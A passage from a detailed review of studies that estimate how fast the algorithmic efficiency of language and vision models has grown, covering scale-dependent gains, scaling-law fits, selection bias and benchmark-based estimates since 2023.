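When a few changes supply most of the gain, the growth rate for a period depends heavily on whether it includes one of them. Gundlach's follow-up, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, uses an earlier version of the experiments and reports that models of about 10^18 FLOP gained 155× in efficiency over 2012–2023, but only 2.85× over 2019–2023, after the Transformer had arrived. These figures imply a gain of 54× over 2012–2019, and a slowdown from 1.8× a year in that period to 1.3× a year afterwards. However, the NanoGPT speedrun's trend implies a gain of 6.8× over 2019–2023, and Gundlach thinks it likely that the experiments missed some innovations from those years. The apparent slowdown may therefore result mostly from which changes the team tested.

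Faster growth in compute can also raise measured efficiency growth without any new idea. Suppose developers switch from LSTMs to Transformers once and afterwards change only the amount of compute. A Transformer trained with 10^18 FLOP has a 30-fold efficiency advantage over an LSTM, and this advantage grows as the cube root of the Transformer's compute, so eight times the compute doubles it. (The 63% yearly growth above implies a similar exponent, about 0.35.) Suppose also that training compute grows by 3× a year for three years, then by 8× a year for another three.

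| Year | Transformer's compute (FLOP) | LSTM's compute for the same loss (FLOP) | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^18 | 3.0 × 10^19 | 30× |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^19 | 2.4 × 10^21 | 90× |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10^22 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 720× |

The gain grows by 1.44× a year in the first three years and 2× a year in the next three. Its log growth rate rises from 0.37 to 0.69, so the rate of progress appears nearly to double, although the algorithm stays the same. In this example, the gain's measured log growth rate is always one-third that of compute.

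Whether a real study would report this acceleration depends on its method. Researchers who retrained models to a fixed loss, as Hernandez and Brown did for images, would find no progress over the six years, because a Transformer needs the same compute to reach that loss in every year. The acceleration appears when they compare each year's largest model with an old reference. It can also appear in statistical fits that assume the same gain at every scale and attribute the rest to the passage of time. Byrnes (2026) argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that this explains much of the rate Ho and colleagues reported. In his example, the Transformer's advantage grows tenfold between 2018 and 2025 through scaling alone, which a fit would record as new progress of about 1.4× a year.

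One commenter on Byrnes's post doubted that the fit would have this error. They argued that if later models did no better with the same compute, a fit to many Transformers of different sizes and dates should show no progress. But they conceded that compute and release date are strongly correlated in the data, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

The comparison with LSTMs matters less for recent periods. Nearly all language models released since 2023 are Transformers, so a study limited to those models has no LSTMs as an older baseline. Rising compute would inflate the study's estimate of efficiency growth only through newer methods whose gains depend on scale. Mixture-of-experts designs are an obvious candidate.

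Forethought estimates how much slower progress would have been without growth in compute. Using figures from the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, it puts the efficiency gain for 2017–2025 at 21,400× with compute rising as it did, and at 155× with compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP. Efficiency doubles about every 7 months (3.3× a year) in the first case and every 13 months (1.9× a year) in the second. Gundlach and colleagues assign the same 155× to 2012–2023, which gives a doubling time of 18 months. The switch to Transformers accounts for most of the fixed-compute gain in either period.

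Forethought concludes that a legal cap on the size of training runs would hold back capabilities for longer than if algorithmic efficiency steadily tripled every year. It is less sure about future progress at fixed compute. Past gains at fixed compute were slower than people thought, but larger compute budgets may make new kinds of improvement possible, in which case past gains are a poor guide to future ones.

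### Objections to the experiments

Anson Ho, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, finds the case for scale dependence fairly persuasive. If efficiency grew 10× a year, it would have risen a million-fold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which is hard to believe because the two designs are fairly similar. But he objects that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to budgets of 10^23 FLOP from experiments of at most 10^18 FLOP, and below 10^17 for LSTMs. The strength of scale dependence might change over such a range.

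The current version of the paper ends its extrapolation at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and tests how much the extrapolation affects the result. If the gap between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger, and the curves still match the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain ranges from 485× to 35,860×, or 1.8× to 2.6× a year. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the log gain throughout this range, so the conclusion that they matter most depends less on the extrapolation than the 3,360× total does. The test doesn't cover the possibility that a curve bends beyond the measured range.

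A separate problem with the small models is that poor settings can make a design look worse than it is. Gundlach and colleagues' exponent for Transformers agrees with one larger study, which found 0.092 to 0.106, but is well below the 0.154 that Hoffmann and colleagues found with different data. They had little earlier work on LSTMs to check against. They tried networks with two layers, which did worse than those with one, but they acknowledge that better settings at each size might narrow the gap. Researchers took years to learn how to scale Transformers well, and few have put similar effort into LSTMs.

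Another commenter on Byrnes's post listed many techniques that the experiments omit but that recent models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, use. A member of the team replied that the paper was meant to account for Ho and colleagues' estimate, which ends in 2023, and that most of these techniques came later. That answers the objection for 2012–2023, but it means the experiments provide no evidence on whether progress sped up after 2023.

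Data may be the most important omission, because Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same collection of web text and took the effect of better data from other studies. Most of the older web collections in one large comparison were within a factor of 3 of each other, although the researchers who made the comparison claim a 10-fold gain for their own collection. In his follow-up, Gundlach estimates that better data and better use of it would raise the speedrun's rate since 2019 from 1.6× to about 2.2× a year. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined model designs from GPT-2 to the 2024 model OLMo 2 with data sets from 2019 to 2025. Patel and Han write that a naive reading of their result would credit better data with most of the progress between 2019 and 2024.

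Gains from data may also depend on scale. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training text helped at small compute budgets but did harm at large ones. If that holds generally, small experiments would overstate the gains from data at the frontier, whereas they understate the benefit of the Transformer.

The experiments also leave out post-training, including the training of reasoning models. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning works much better in large models but knows of no study that measures how its gain varies with compute. Anson Ho notes that capabilities improved in the year before his February 2026 article without much growth in training compute, which scale dependence alone cannot explain. He thinks better data is the more likely reason.

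## Statistical fits to published vision and language models, 2012–2023

Published results cover many more models than experiments do, including large ones, because experiments are limited to the methods and model sizes that someone has paid to retrain. Researchers can fit a curve to the published results that relates a model's performance to its inputs and release date. If newer models do better than older ones with the same inputs, the difference counts as algorithmic progress. Erdil and Besiroglu did this for image classifiers, and Ho and colleagues, a team that included both of them, did it for language models. Both fits assume that a year of progress multiplies the value of the inputs by the same factor at every scale. The experiments described above cast doubt on that assumption.

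### From scaling law to halving time

The method is easiest to follow for language models. Ho and colleagues started from the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published with Chinchilla in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that no model can remove, and the other two terms are the extra loss from having too few parameters and too little data. To represent progress, the team let both terms shrink by a constant percentage each year:

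L = E + (A/N^α) e^(−a(Y − Y0)) + (B/D^β) e^(−b(Y − Y0)),

where Y is the release date and Y0 a reference year. One year of progress multiplies the data term by e^(−b). With unchanged methods, a developer would have to multiply the amount of data by e^(b/β) to get the same reduction, so b/β is the log growth rate of data efficiency. In the same way, a/α is the rate for parameters. Because training compute is roughly 6ND, the two rates add up to the rate for compute:

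g = a/α + b/β.

The March 2024 preprint gives α as 0.068, a as 0.004, β as 0.040 and b as 0.036. With these values, g = 0.06 + 0.90 = 0.96, which is a halving time of 8.7 months. The reported figure of 8.4 months is the median from bootstrapping, or repeating the fit on many data sets drawn at random from the original one.

Almost all of this progress appears in the data term, but that split is unreliable. Neither a nor b differs significantly from zero on its own. Bootstrap samples with a high value for one tend to have a low value for the other, so the fit estimates their sum more precisely than either value alone.

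Each rate of progress is a yearly coefficient divided by a scaling exponent, so the exponents matter as much as the coefficients. With β at 0.040, doubling the data removes only 2.7% of the data term, while a year of better methods removes 3.5%, as much as a 2.5-fold increase in data would. A fit that underestimates how much extra data helps will therefore overestimate progress. In an extreme case, Ho and colleagues replaced parameters and data with a single term for total compute, and the exponent fell to 0.004 and the halving time to between one and five months. They rejected this version, which predicted new results very badly.

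### ImageNet classifiers

Erdil and Besiroglu fitted 124 image classifiers that other researchers had tested on ImageNet. They took at most three models from each paper and left out later re-implementations of old networks. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so they used a different formula:

P = σ(C) × σ(D).

P is the share of images that a network labels correctly with its first guess, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. C rises by 0.159 for each year after 2012 and by 0.154 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute. D rises in the same way with the year and the logarithm of the number of training images, but its coefficients are much smaller. A shortage of either compute or data therefore limits accuracy. For accurate networks, the formula is close to the scaling law for language models, with the error rate in place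 of the loss.

Dividing the yearly coefficient by the compute coefficient gives the rate of progress, which the paper reports as 1.01 a year, with a 95% interval of 0.25 to 2.15. The paper writes these figures as percentages, but they are log growth rates, so 1.01 means 2.7× a year. The better-known figure of nine months is the mean halving time over the bootstrap samples (8.95 months, with an interval of 3.55 to 25.40), which converts to 2.5× a year. Averaging halving times gives extra weight to the slowest samples.

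Both figures measure only improvements in the use of compute. The fit gives a further 0.38 a year for better use of training images, but the interval runs from −0.47 to 1.34. The language estimate instead combines improvements in the use of parameters and data.

The central estimate is much shorter than the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown found by retraining, although the interval includes that figure. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that AlexNet's accuracy was too easy a target. To show how much the target matters, they used their fitted curve to calculate halving times for several accuracies.

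| First-guess accuracy | Halving time (months) | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 | 2.9× |
| 70% | 7.5 | 3.0× |
| 80% | 6.7 | 3.5× |
| 84% | 5.4 | 4.7× |
| 88% | 0.67 | about 250,000× |

The last row follows from the shape of the formula. With the 1.28 million images that AlexNet used, the fitted coefficients cap accuracy at about 86% in 2012 and 88% in 2022, regardless of compute. The compute needed approaches infinity as accuracy nears the cap, so even a small rise in the cap greatly reduces the compute needed there.

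The table does not support their explanation for the gap. AlexNet's first-guess accuracy was about 63%, and at that level the curve still gives a halving time of less than eight months, half of what Hernandez and Brown measured. They also suggest that retrained old networks benefit from newer software libraries, which would make the old methods look better than they were. But faster libraries save time rather than operations, and Hernandez and Brown counted operations. The interval may be wide enough to explain the gap on its own.

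The fit cannot show whether progress sped up, because it assumes a constant rate. Erdil and Besiroglu made this assumption because estimating efficiency separately for each year would have required many models from every year, and most of theirs were recent. They warn readers not to conclude that the pace was constant.

The vision study attributes 65% of the gain in accuracy between AlexNet and ResNet-50 to algorithms, but only 31% to 35% of the gain between ResNet-50 and three later networks. This drop is not evidence that algorithmic progress slowed, because the fit applies the same yearly rate throughout. It mainly reflects how much more compute and data the later networks used.

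### Language models and the revised estimate

Ho and colleagues collected results for more than 400 language models and had enough information to use 231. They measured performance by perplexity, the exponential of the loss, on passages from Wikipedia and on Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. They compared about 90 versions of the statistical model by leaving out one language model at a time and predicting its result from the others. Their preferred version sets E to zero, because they could not estimate it from the data, and gives each benchmark its own A and B.

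The version published at the NeurIPS conference later in 2024 has different figures. The table gives 95% intervals for both.

| Publication | Fit | Halving time (months) | 95% interval | Log growth rate | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | Preferred version | 8.4 | 4.5 to 14.3 | 0.99 | 2.7× |
| Preprint | Ten best versions | 7.8 | 1.5 to 17.6 | 1.07 | 2.9× |
| NeurIPS | Preferred version | 6.1 | 2.4 to 14.8 | 1.36 | 3.9× |
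| NeurIPS | All main versions | 7.5 | 0.9 to 24.6 | 1.11 | 3.0× |

In the main text of their conference paper, Ho and colleagues give narrower ranges for the halving time, 3.3 to 11.3 months for their preferred version and 1.7 to 22.5 months across versions. Both are 90% intervals, although they label the second as 95% in the main text and treat it as 90% in the abstract and an appendix. They are sceptical of the very short halving times at the lower ends.

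In an appendix, Ho and colleagues give two reasons for the changes. They rechecked their data and corrected the errors they found, and they changed how they pooled results. The ten best fits in the preprint could include the same version several times with slightly different settings. They now include each version only once, which better represents the disagreement between versions.

The preferred rate became faster mainly because the published estimate of the exponent β fell from 0.040 to 0.030. The yearly coefficient for data, b, hardly changed, going from 0.036 to 0.038. Together, these changes raised b/β from 0.90 to 1.27, whereas the new b with the old β would have given only 0.95. Extra training data looked less useful in the fit to the corrected data, so nearly the same yearly improvement counted as more progress.

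The estimated log growth rate rose by more than a third between two publications that cover the same years. Comparing estimates by publication date would therefore make algorithmic progress appear to accelerate.

Both publications also report what happens under other reasonable assumptions.

| Change to the preferred version | Preprint (months) | NeurIPS (months) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 6.1 |
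| Estimate the minimum loss E | 8.8 | 5.4 |
| Allow for vocabulary size | 8.0 | 5.5 |
| Allow for similarity between models from one paper | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Count repeated passes through the data | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| The same, assuming one pass where unknown | 9.1 | 1.7 |
| Count repeated passes at a declining value | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| The same, assuming one pass where unknown | 9.2 | 5.8 |

The 1.7-month estimate in the sixth row is not statistically different from no progress, and Ho and colleagues see strong reasons to distrust a count that values the hundredth pass through a data set as much as the first. The other rows' halving times range from 3.0 to 9.2 months, or 16× to 2.5× a year. Different ways of analysing the same set of models can therefore produce most of the spread among estimates for different periods.

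As a simpler check that doesn't use the scaling law, the team looked for models that matched the perplexity of a well-known one and plotted how much compute they had used. In the preprint, the halving time was 14.9 months for models matching Megatron-LM, 5.9 for GPT-2 and 6.9 for Gopher. In the conference version, it was 11.7 months for Megatron-LM and 16.6 for ALiBi, or 2.0× and 1.7× a year. All of these models date from 2019 to 2023, so the conference figures don't suggest that progress in those years was faster than the average since 2012. But each trend line is based on only a few models, and the team does not rely on these estimates.

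Ho and colleagues also extrapolated their rate to a total gain of 22,000×, which Gundlach and colleagues later tried to explain. The extrapolation starts in 2014, the year of the earliest model in the data with known training compute, but Gundlach and colleagues describe the gain as covering 2012 to 2023. The gain works out to 3.0× a year over nine years, or 2.5× a year over eleven. No pair of models in the data shows a gain of 10,000× or more.

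### Testing for a change of rate

The most direct evidence on acceleration before 2023 comes from the variant in which Ho and colleagues let the rate change once, at the start of a chosen year. They tested each year from 2016 to 2020. The median halving time was shorter after the cutoff in all five cases. The difference was pronounced for 2017 and usually marginal for the other years. They conclude that this is not strong evidence of a drastic speedup, but that a smaller one remains possible. The paper shows the results in a chart and does not give numerical halving times for before and after each cutoff.

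Most models stay on the same side of the cutoff from one test to the next, so the five tests largely repeat one another. Their results all go in the same direction, but this is weaker support than five independent tests would provide.

The 2017 result is also fragile. Moving the cutoff from 2017 to 2018 only shifts the models published in 2017 from the later group to the earlier one, but it removed most of the difference. The data before 2017 are sparse, so a few models largely determine the earlier rate, which is a more likely explanation than the arrival of the Transformer. The earliest GPT-type Transformer in the data dates from 2018, so these models are in the later group under either cutoff.

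By a rough calculation, the rates before and after the cutoff would have to differ by about 1.27 on the log scale for the difference to be statistically significant, which would take a jump from 2.7× to nearly 10× a year. This threshold equals the width of the preprint's 95% interval for the whole period, assuming that each side of the cutoff has half the models and that nothing else reduces precision. In practice the difference would have to be larger, because a trend is harder to estimate over fewer years.

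Changes in how researchers tested language models could also look like a change in the rate of progress. Around the time of the first GPT model, developers switched from using whole words as tokens to using pieces of words. In one experiment on an earlier type of network, this alone cut perplexity by about 30%. Ho and colleagues estimate that better pretraining methods lower perplexity by about 10% a year, so the switch would look like more than three years of progress at once. They acknowledge that the switch may exaggerate the improvement from GPT onwards. Adjusting for vocabulary size hardly changed their estimated rate of progress for the whole period, but a one-off shift matters more in a comparison of the years before and after it.

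Models also began to process longer passages, which makes the next token easier to predict. The team estimates from published scaling results that the yearly drop in loss from this change was 10% to 60% as large as the drop from algorithmic progress. This is a kind of progress too, but if passage lengths grew faster in some years than in others, the measured rate of progress would also have varied.

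In an article from MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, Besiroglu interprets the evidence as favouring algorithmic progress "at a roughly constant rate". He attributes the falling share of improvement due to algorithms to a large increase in compute. The before-and-after test is consistent with this, but its statistical power is low, so it is also consistent with a substantial acceleration.

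### Progress with and without Transformers

Because the Transformer was such a large single change, Ho and colleagues tried to measure progress without it by fitting only the 127 models of other designs, mostly LSTMs and similar networks. The central estimate of the halving time was 8.8 months, almost the same as for the full data, but the 95% interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months.

A negative halving time means that methods got worse, so the compute needed for a given loss doubled instead of halving. The interval cannot be converted into a range of yearly rates in the usual way, because it includes halving times near zero, which would mean impossibly fast change, and excludes an infinite halving time, which would mean no progress. Half the data set was too little to show whether the older designs were improving, so the similarity between 8.8 and 8.4 months is not evidence that progress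 was equally fast without Transformers.

The team also kept all the models and added a term that lowers the loss of Transformers by a fixed percentage. In the preprint, the estimated reduction was 4.6%, equivalent to 7.2 times as much training compute (interval 3.3 to 45.7). The team describes this as nearly two years' worth of algorithmic progress, or about a fifth of the nine-year total on a log scale. In the conference version, the compute equivalent is 9.6 times.

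Adding a separate term for the Transformer raises the log growth rate implied by the preprint's coefficients from 0.96 to about 1.45. This increase is hard to believe, because the new term should account for some of the progress otherwise attributed to the yearly trend. It shows how loosely the data determine the individual coefficients.

A fixed percentage also does not allow for a Transformer advantage that grows with compute. Another version does, by giving Transformers their own scaling exponents. In the preprint, it predicted the left-out models slightly worse than the preferred version. With Ho and colleagues' corrected data, it predicted them slightly better, with a mean squared error of 0.044 compared with 0.047 for the preferred version. The difference is small, but it weakens the case for applying one rate of progress at every scale.

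### Selection bias

All these fits assume that developers in a given year have equally good methods. In practice some have better methods than others, and the quality of their methods affects how much data and compute they choose to use. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows that this can bias the estimated rate in either direction.

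To keep the mathematics simple, Whitfill assumes that only data limit performance and that the minimum loss is zero. The logarithm of the loss is then

ln L = ln B − β ln D − b(Y − Y0) − βε,

where ε measures how much more data-efficient a developer's methods are than the average for that year. Researchers cannot observe ε, so they leave it out. If developers with better methods also use more data, the fit credits the data with part of what the methods achieved. It then overestimates β and underestimates progress. If developers with better methods use less data, the errors go the other way.

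Whitfill finds either pattern plausible. A company with strong data engineering may have both the largest data set and the best methods. But if Anthropic could beat a rival's best model with a modest data set, and cared only about being ahead, it would have no reason to collect more data.

The size of the bias depends on three quantities. Let g be the true rate b/β, and let s be the yearly log growth of data sets. Let q describe the link between data and methods within a year, so that ten times as much data goes with methods 10^q times as efficient. In these terms, the result that Whitfill derives for large samples becomes

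estimated rate = (g − qs)/(1 + q).

With no link, q is zero and the estimate is correct.

Whitfill ran a simulation using the dates and data-set sizes from the language-model study, with the true log growth rate set at 0.45 (1.6× per year). The simulation generated 1,000 artificial sets of results for each strength of correlation between data and methods. With a correlation of 0.5, the average estimate was 0.165 (1.2× per year). With a correlation of −0.5, it was 0.93 (2.5× per year), close to what the preprint had found. Whitfill cautions against taking the exact numbers seriously, because they depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much developers differ.

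β was about 0.37 in training experiments with fixed methods but 0.04 in the fit to published models. The gap suggests that developers with better methods used less data. As a first pass, Whitfill divides the first figure by the second and concludes that the fit may overstate progress about ninefold.

Selection cannot account for all of that gap. Because ε averages out over time, selection changes how the fit divides the yearly fall in loss between more data and better methods, but not the total, b + βs. In the preprint this total is 0.036 + 0.040s. If β is really 0.37, then b must be 0.036 − 0.33s, which is negative whenever data sets grow by more than about 12% a year. Data sets for language models grew far faster than that, so a β of 0.37 would imply that methods got worse.

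Some of the gap probably comes from the different formulas. The experimental exponent describes only the loss above the minimum, while the preferred fit has no minimum and describes the whole loss, which gives a flatter curve. Ho and colleagues also point out that most of their models lie in a range of compute where steep and flat scaling laws look similar. Whitfill acknowledges that the exponents could differ for many reasons besides selection.

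Writing for Epoch AI, Anson Ho calls the assumption of equal quality across laboratories "clearly false" and the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thinks progress is probably several-fold a year, partly because different approaches all yield estimates of fast growth. But most of those approaches also use published models whose developers chose their own training budgets, so they may share the bias.

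### Selection bias and comparisons between periods

A constant bias might matter little when comparing periods, but the link between methods and data could have changed, for example as language modelling moved from university groups to companies with large budgets. The table applies the formula above to two invented cases in which data sets double every year (s = 0.7) and researchers fit each period separately.

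| Case | Period | True log growth rate | q | Estimated log growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False acceleration | Early | 1.00 (2.7×) | 0.2 | 0.72 (2.0×) |
| False acceleration | Late | 1.00 (2.7×) | −0.2 | 1.43 (4.2×) |
| Hidden acceleration | Early | 0.80 (2.2×) | −0.1 | 0.97 (2.6×) |
| Hidden acceleration | Late | 1.30 (3.7×) | 0.2 | 0.97 (2.6×) |

In the false acceleration case, the developers with the most data have the best methods in the early period and below-average methods in the late one. Methods improve at the same pace throughout, but the estimated rate doubles. In the hidden acceleration case, the true rate rises by more than 60% but the estimate stays the same. The links between data and methods in these cases are moderate, since a q of 0.2 means that a developer with ten times as much data has methods about 1.6 times as efficient.

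The estimated rate can rise even if neither the link nor the true rate changes. If q stays at −0.2 and the true rate at 1.00, but data sets go from doubling to quadrupling each year, the estimated rate rises from 1.43 to 1.60, or from 4.2× to 5.0× a year. The same reasoning applies to the number of parameters. Epoch AI dates an acceleration in the growth of training compute to around 2018, in the middle of the cutoffs that Ho and colleagues tested. If better methods went with smaller training runs, that acceleration alone would have made later algorithmic progress look faster.

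Larger data sets would narrow the confidence intervals but would not remove this bias. Whitfill proposes either running experiments that assign compute or methods at random, or looking for events that changed developers' compute budgets without affecting their methods.

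## Estimates from benchmark scores and training compute since 2023

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used data on language models that ended in 2023 and measured how well each model predicted text. That measure misses most of the gains from post-training. Researchers who study later models therefore use benchmark scores, and their central estimates range from about 3× to 60× a year.

One method tracks the lowest training compute used by any model to reach a given benchmark score over time. If the lowest compute for a score of 50% falls from 10^25 FLOP in January 2024 to 10^24 FLOP a year later, efficiency at that score has grown tenfold. This method requires no assumption about how scores depend on compute, but few models set new records, so each trend line has only a handful of points.

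The alternative is to fit a line to many models at once:

capability = k ln(training compute) + b.

Here k is the rise in capability when compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) and methods stay the same, while b measures the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer still using last year's methods would need exp(Δb/k) times as much compute to reach the same capability as one using the new methods. The log growth rate of efficiency is therefore Δb/k, so any error in k produces an error in this rate.

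### A capability index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted this line to models released since 2023. Because single benchmarks become too easy so quickly, the team built a capability index from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Each model has a capability, each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and the predicted score is

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)),

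where σ is the logistic function. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 of 2.65. The team used no information about dates or compute to build the index, so it has no trend built in.

Newer models usually have both more compute and better methods, which makes the two effects hard to separate. To isolate k, the team compared models within three Meta families, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. The four models from each family differed in size but were trained with the same methods and data. The average k was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds 0.39 to a model's capability.

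With this k, b rose by 0.297 a year among models that were the most capable when released. That gives exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year. When the team instead followed the models with the highest b, regardless of capability, the estimate was 9× a year. The table shows both estimates for different sets of models used to estimate k, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Models used to estimate k | k | Yearly factor, most capable models | Yearly factor, best methods |
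|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× (2–10×) | 8× (6–10×) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× (1–10×) | 4× (3–6×) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× (7–50×) | 30× (20–40×) |
| Average of the three families | 0.168 | 6× | 9× |
| All models with known compute | 0.22 | 2.7× (1.1–6.5×) | 3.5× (2.6–4.8×) |

The estimate is so sensitive to k because efficiency gets the credit for whatever compute does not explain. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 a year. If their training compute grew by 4.5× a year, the figure that Tadepalli uses, its log growth rate was 1.50, and

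g = 0.55/k − 1.50.

A k of 0.20 gives 1.25, or 3.5× a year, while a k of 0.12 gives 3.08, or 22× a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. The intervals in the table treat each k as exact, although each family's value comes from only four models.

The lowest estimates, in the last row, probably overstate compute's contribution, since this version of k does not account for differences in methods. The team also ran an ordinary regression on compute and release date, which gave 20× a year (7–40×). Because compute and dates rise together, the regression cannot reliably separate their effects either. The same data therefore support anything from 2.7× to 20× a year, a threefold range on the log scale, and the low end is no faster than the preprint estimate for 2012–2023.

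All these versions assume that k stays constant while b rises, so they do not allow for gains that depend on scale. The team had too little data to test this assumption.

### The least compute that reaches a score

As a check, Ho, Denain and colleagues also took ten overlapping ranges of capability and, within each, fitted a line through the models that had set a new low for training compute. The estimated reductions in compute ranged from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of 10×. They consider this method less reliable than the fit it was meant to check. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Extended over a year, a fivefold reduction each month would be 5^12, or about 240 million×.

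Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) has the same kind of estimate as its main result. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. Scher measured catch-up progress, not the gain in what the largest training budget can achieve. He took scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and compute estimates from Epoch AI. For each threshold on the index, he fitted a line through the record-setting models released between March 2023 and September 2025.

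The median threshold gave 16× a year. A weighted mean of the logarithms gave 57×, rounded to 60× in the title. Scher chose the weights by judgement and gave no weight to thresholds of 50 and above, which had at most two record-setting models each. Most of the gap between the two results comes from the threshold of 45, where records fell over seven months in 2025 at a pace equivalent to 30,000× a year. Without that threshold, the weighted mean would be about 25×.

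One reader objected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 drove the results. Many people believe that the developers of these models used large amounts of compute to compensate for inefficient methods, which would make the models unusually easy to match with less compute. Grok 3 was the first model to reach the threshold of 45, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with roughly a tenth of the compute, a larger reduction than a week of improvement in methods could explain.

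Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The median stayed at 16×, and the weighted mean fell to 44×. The reader accepted that the objection had been wrong as stated, but still distrusted a method whose results varied so widely. Their forecasts for the following year were not far apart. Scher expected the least compute needed to score 65 to fall 20-fold by September 2026, and the reader expected about 13-fold. They disagreed more about whether such a fall measures algorithmic progress.

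Other problems with the data push the estimate up. A model can set a record because someone has underestimated its compute. An early version of the analysis gave about 200× a year for this reason, before Scher corrected the figures for the models responsible. The data also contain few weak models from before 2023. GPT-4 is the first model in them to pass the four lowest thresholds, even though GPT-3.5 Turbo had passed the lowest one months earlier, so the first compute record at that threshold is probably too high. The data also leave out efficient commercial models whose compute isn't publicly known, which pushes the estimate down.

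A comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba avoids some of these problems. Qwen3-30B-A3B was released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute, a rate of about 40× a year. The newer model writes long chains of reasoning before answering, which makes it more expensive to run. This reasoning doesn't explain the whole gain, because the two models were also close in capability before post-training. But the comparison covers only one pair, which Scher chose partly because both models were near the record for efficiency when released.

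Scher's overall estimate for the coming year was 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. In natural logs, the interval runs from 0.69 to 5.30, so it includes the rates that earlier studies found for 2012–2023.

### Records and averages in the same data

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) provide a way to compare the two approaches. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their regression relates the log-odds of the score to the logarithm of training compute, with separate terms for the developer and for three release periods.

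In this regression, efficiency shared across developers rose 7.5-fold between the first period, which ends in September 2023, and the last, which starts in July 2024. The midpoints of the two periods are about 19.5 months apart, so the annual gain is roughly 3.5×. On a mathematics benchmark the gain was 11-fold, or 4.4× a year.

Records fell much faster. The least compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for guessing, dropped 50-fold among ten major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when the researchers included small developers. These drops took at most the 26 months from January 2023 to the end of the data, so they amount to at least 6× and 63× a year. One data set can therefore produce almost the whole range of published estimates, depending on whether researchers track records or averages and whose models they include.

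Records may also fall partly because developers release more models. Mertens and colleagues found that, among models from the same developer and period, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. If efficiency follows a log-normal distribution with this spread, the best of 100 models will typically be about four times as efficient as the best of 10, even if methods have not improved.

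The separate terms for developers also correct for part of the selection bias that Whitfill described. If one company has better methods than another throughout the period, that difference no longer distorts the estimate, but differences between models from the same company still can.

Efficiency mattered much less for the best scores. Mertens and colleagues calculate that growth in compute alone could explain the entire rise in the top MMLU-Pro score. The last model to set a top score in their data, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, was inefficient by the company's own standards. The compute needed to match an old score can therefore fall quickly even while efficiency improves slowly among the top-scoring models.

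Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, give another reason to doubt that efficiency rises equally fast on every task. They used about 7,000 model versions from 2022–2026 and six benchmarks to estimate the upper limit of the scores that models normally reach with a given pretraining budget. On four of the six benchmarks, limits fitted to earlier models held for later ones with an error below 2%. On mathematical reasoning, the limit kept rising. If efficiency had grown several-fold a year on every task, all six limits should have risen, except where scores were already near the maximum.

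### Estimates near 3× a year

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured capability by the time horizon, a measure from the evaluator METR. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. They assume that the time horizon is a power of effective compute, which gives

g = h/γ − c.

Here h and c are the log growth rates of the time horizon and training compute, and γ is the percentage by which the time horizon grows when compute grows by 1% and methods stay the same. The formula has the same form as the one for the capability index, with γ in place of k.

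Whitfill and colleagues estimated γ at 0.454 from models in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, h is 1.19, and if compute grows 4.5× a year, c is 1.50. With these rounded figures, g is 1.19/0.454 − 1.50, or about 1.1, which is 3× a year. From the models in METR's data with known compute, the team calculated a g of 1.265, or 3.5× a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9× to 37×. Epoch AI's list of estimates gives the 3.5× figure as 3×.

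They warn that γ comes from only two model families. For the Qwen models, they inferred time horizons from other benchmarks instead of testing the models on METR's tasks, and their tests of the Llama models were less careful than METR's usual ones. The trend in time horizons also begins in 2019, so the 3.5× average includes several years before 2023 and would only partly reflect a recent speed-up.

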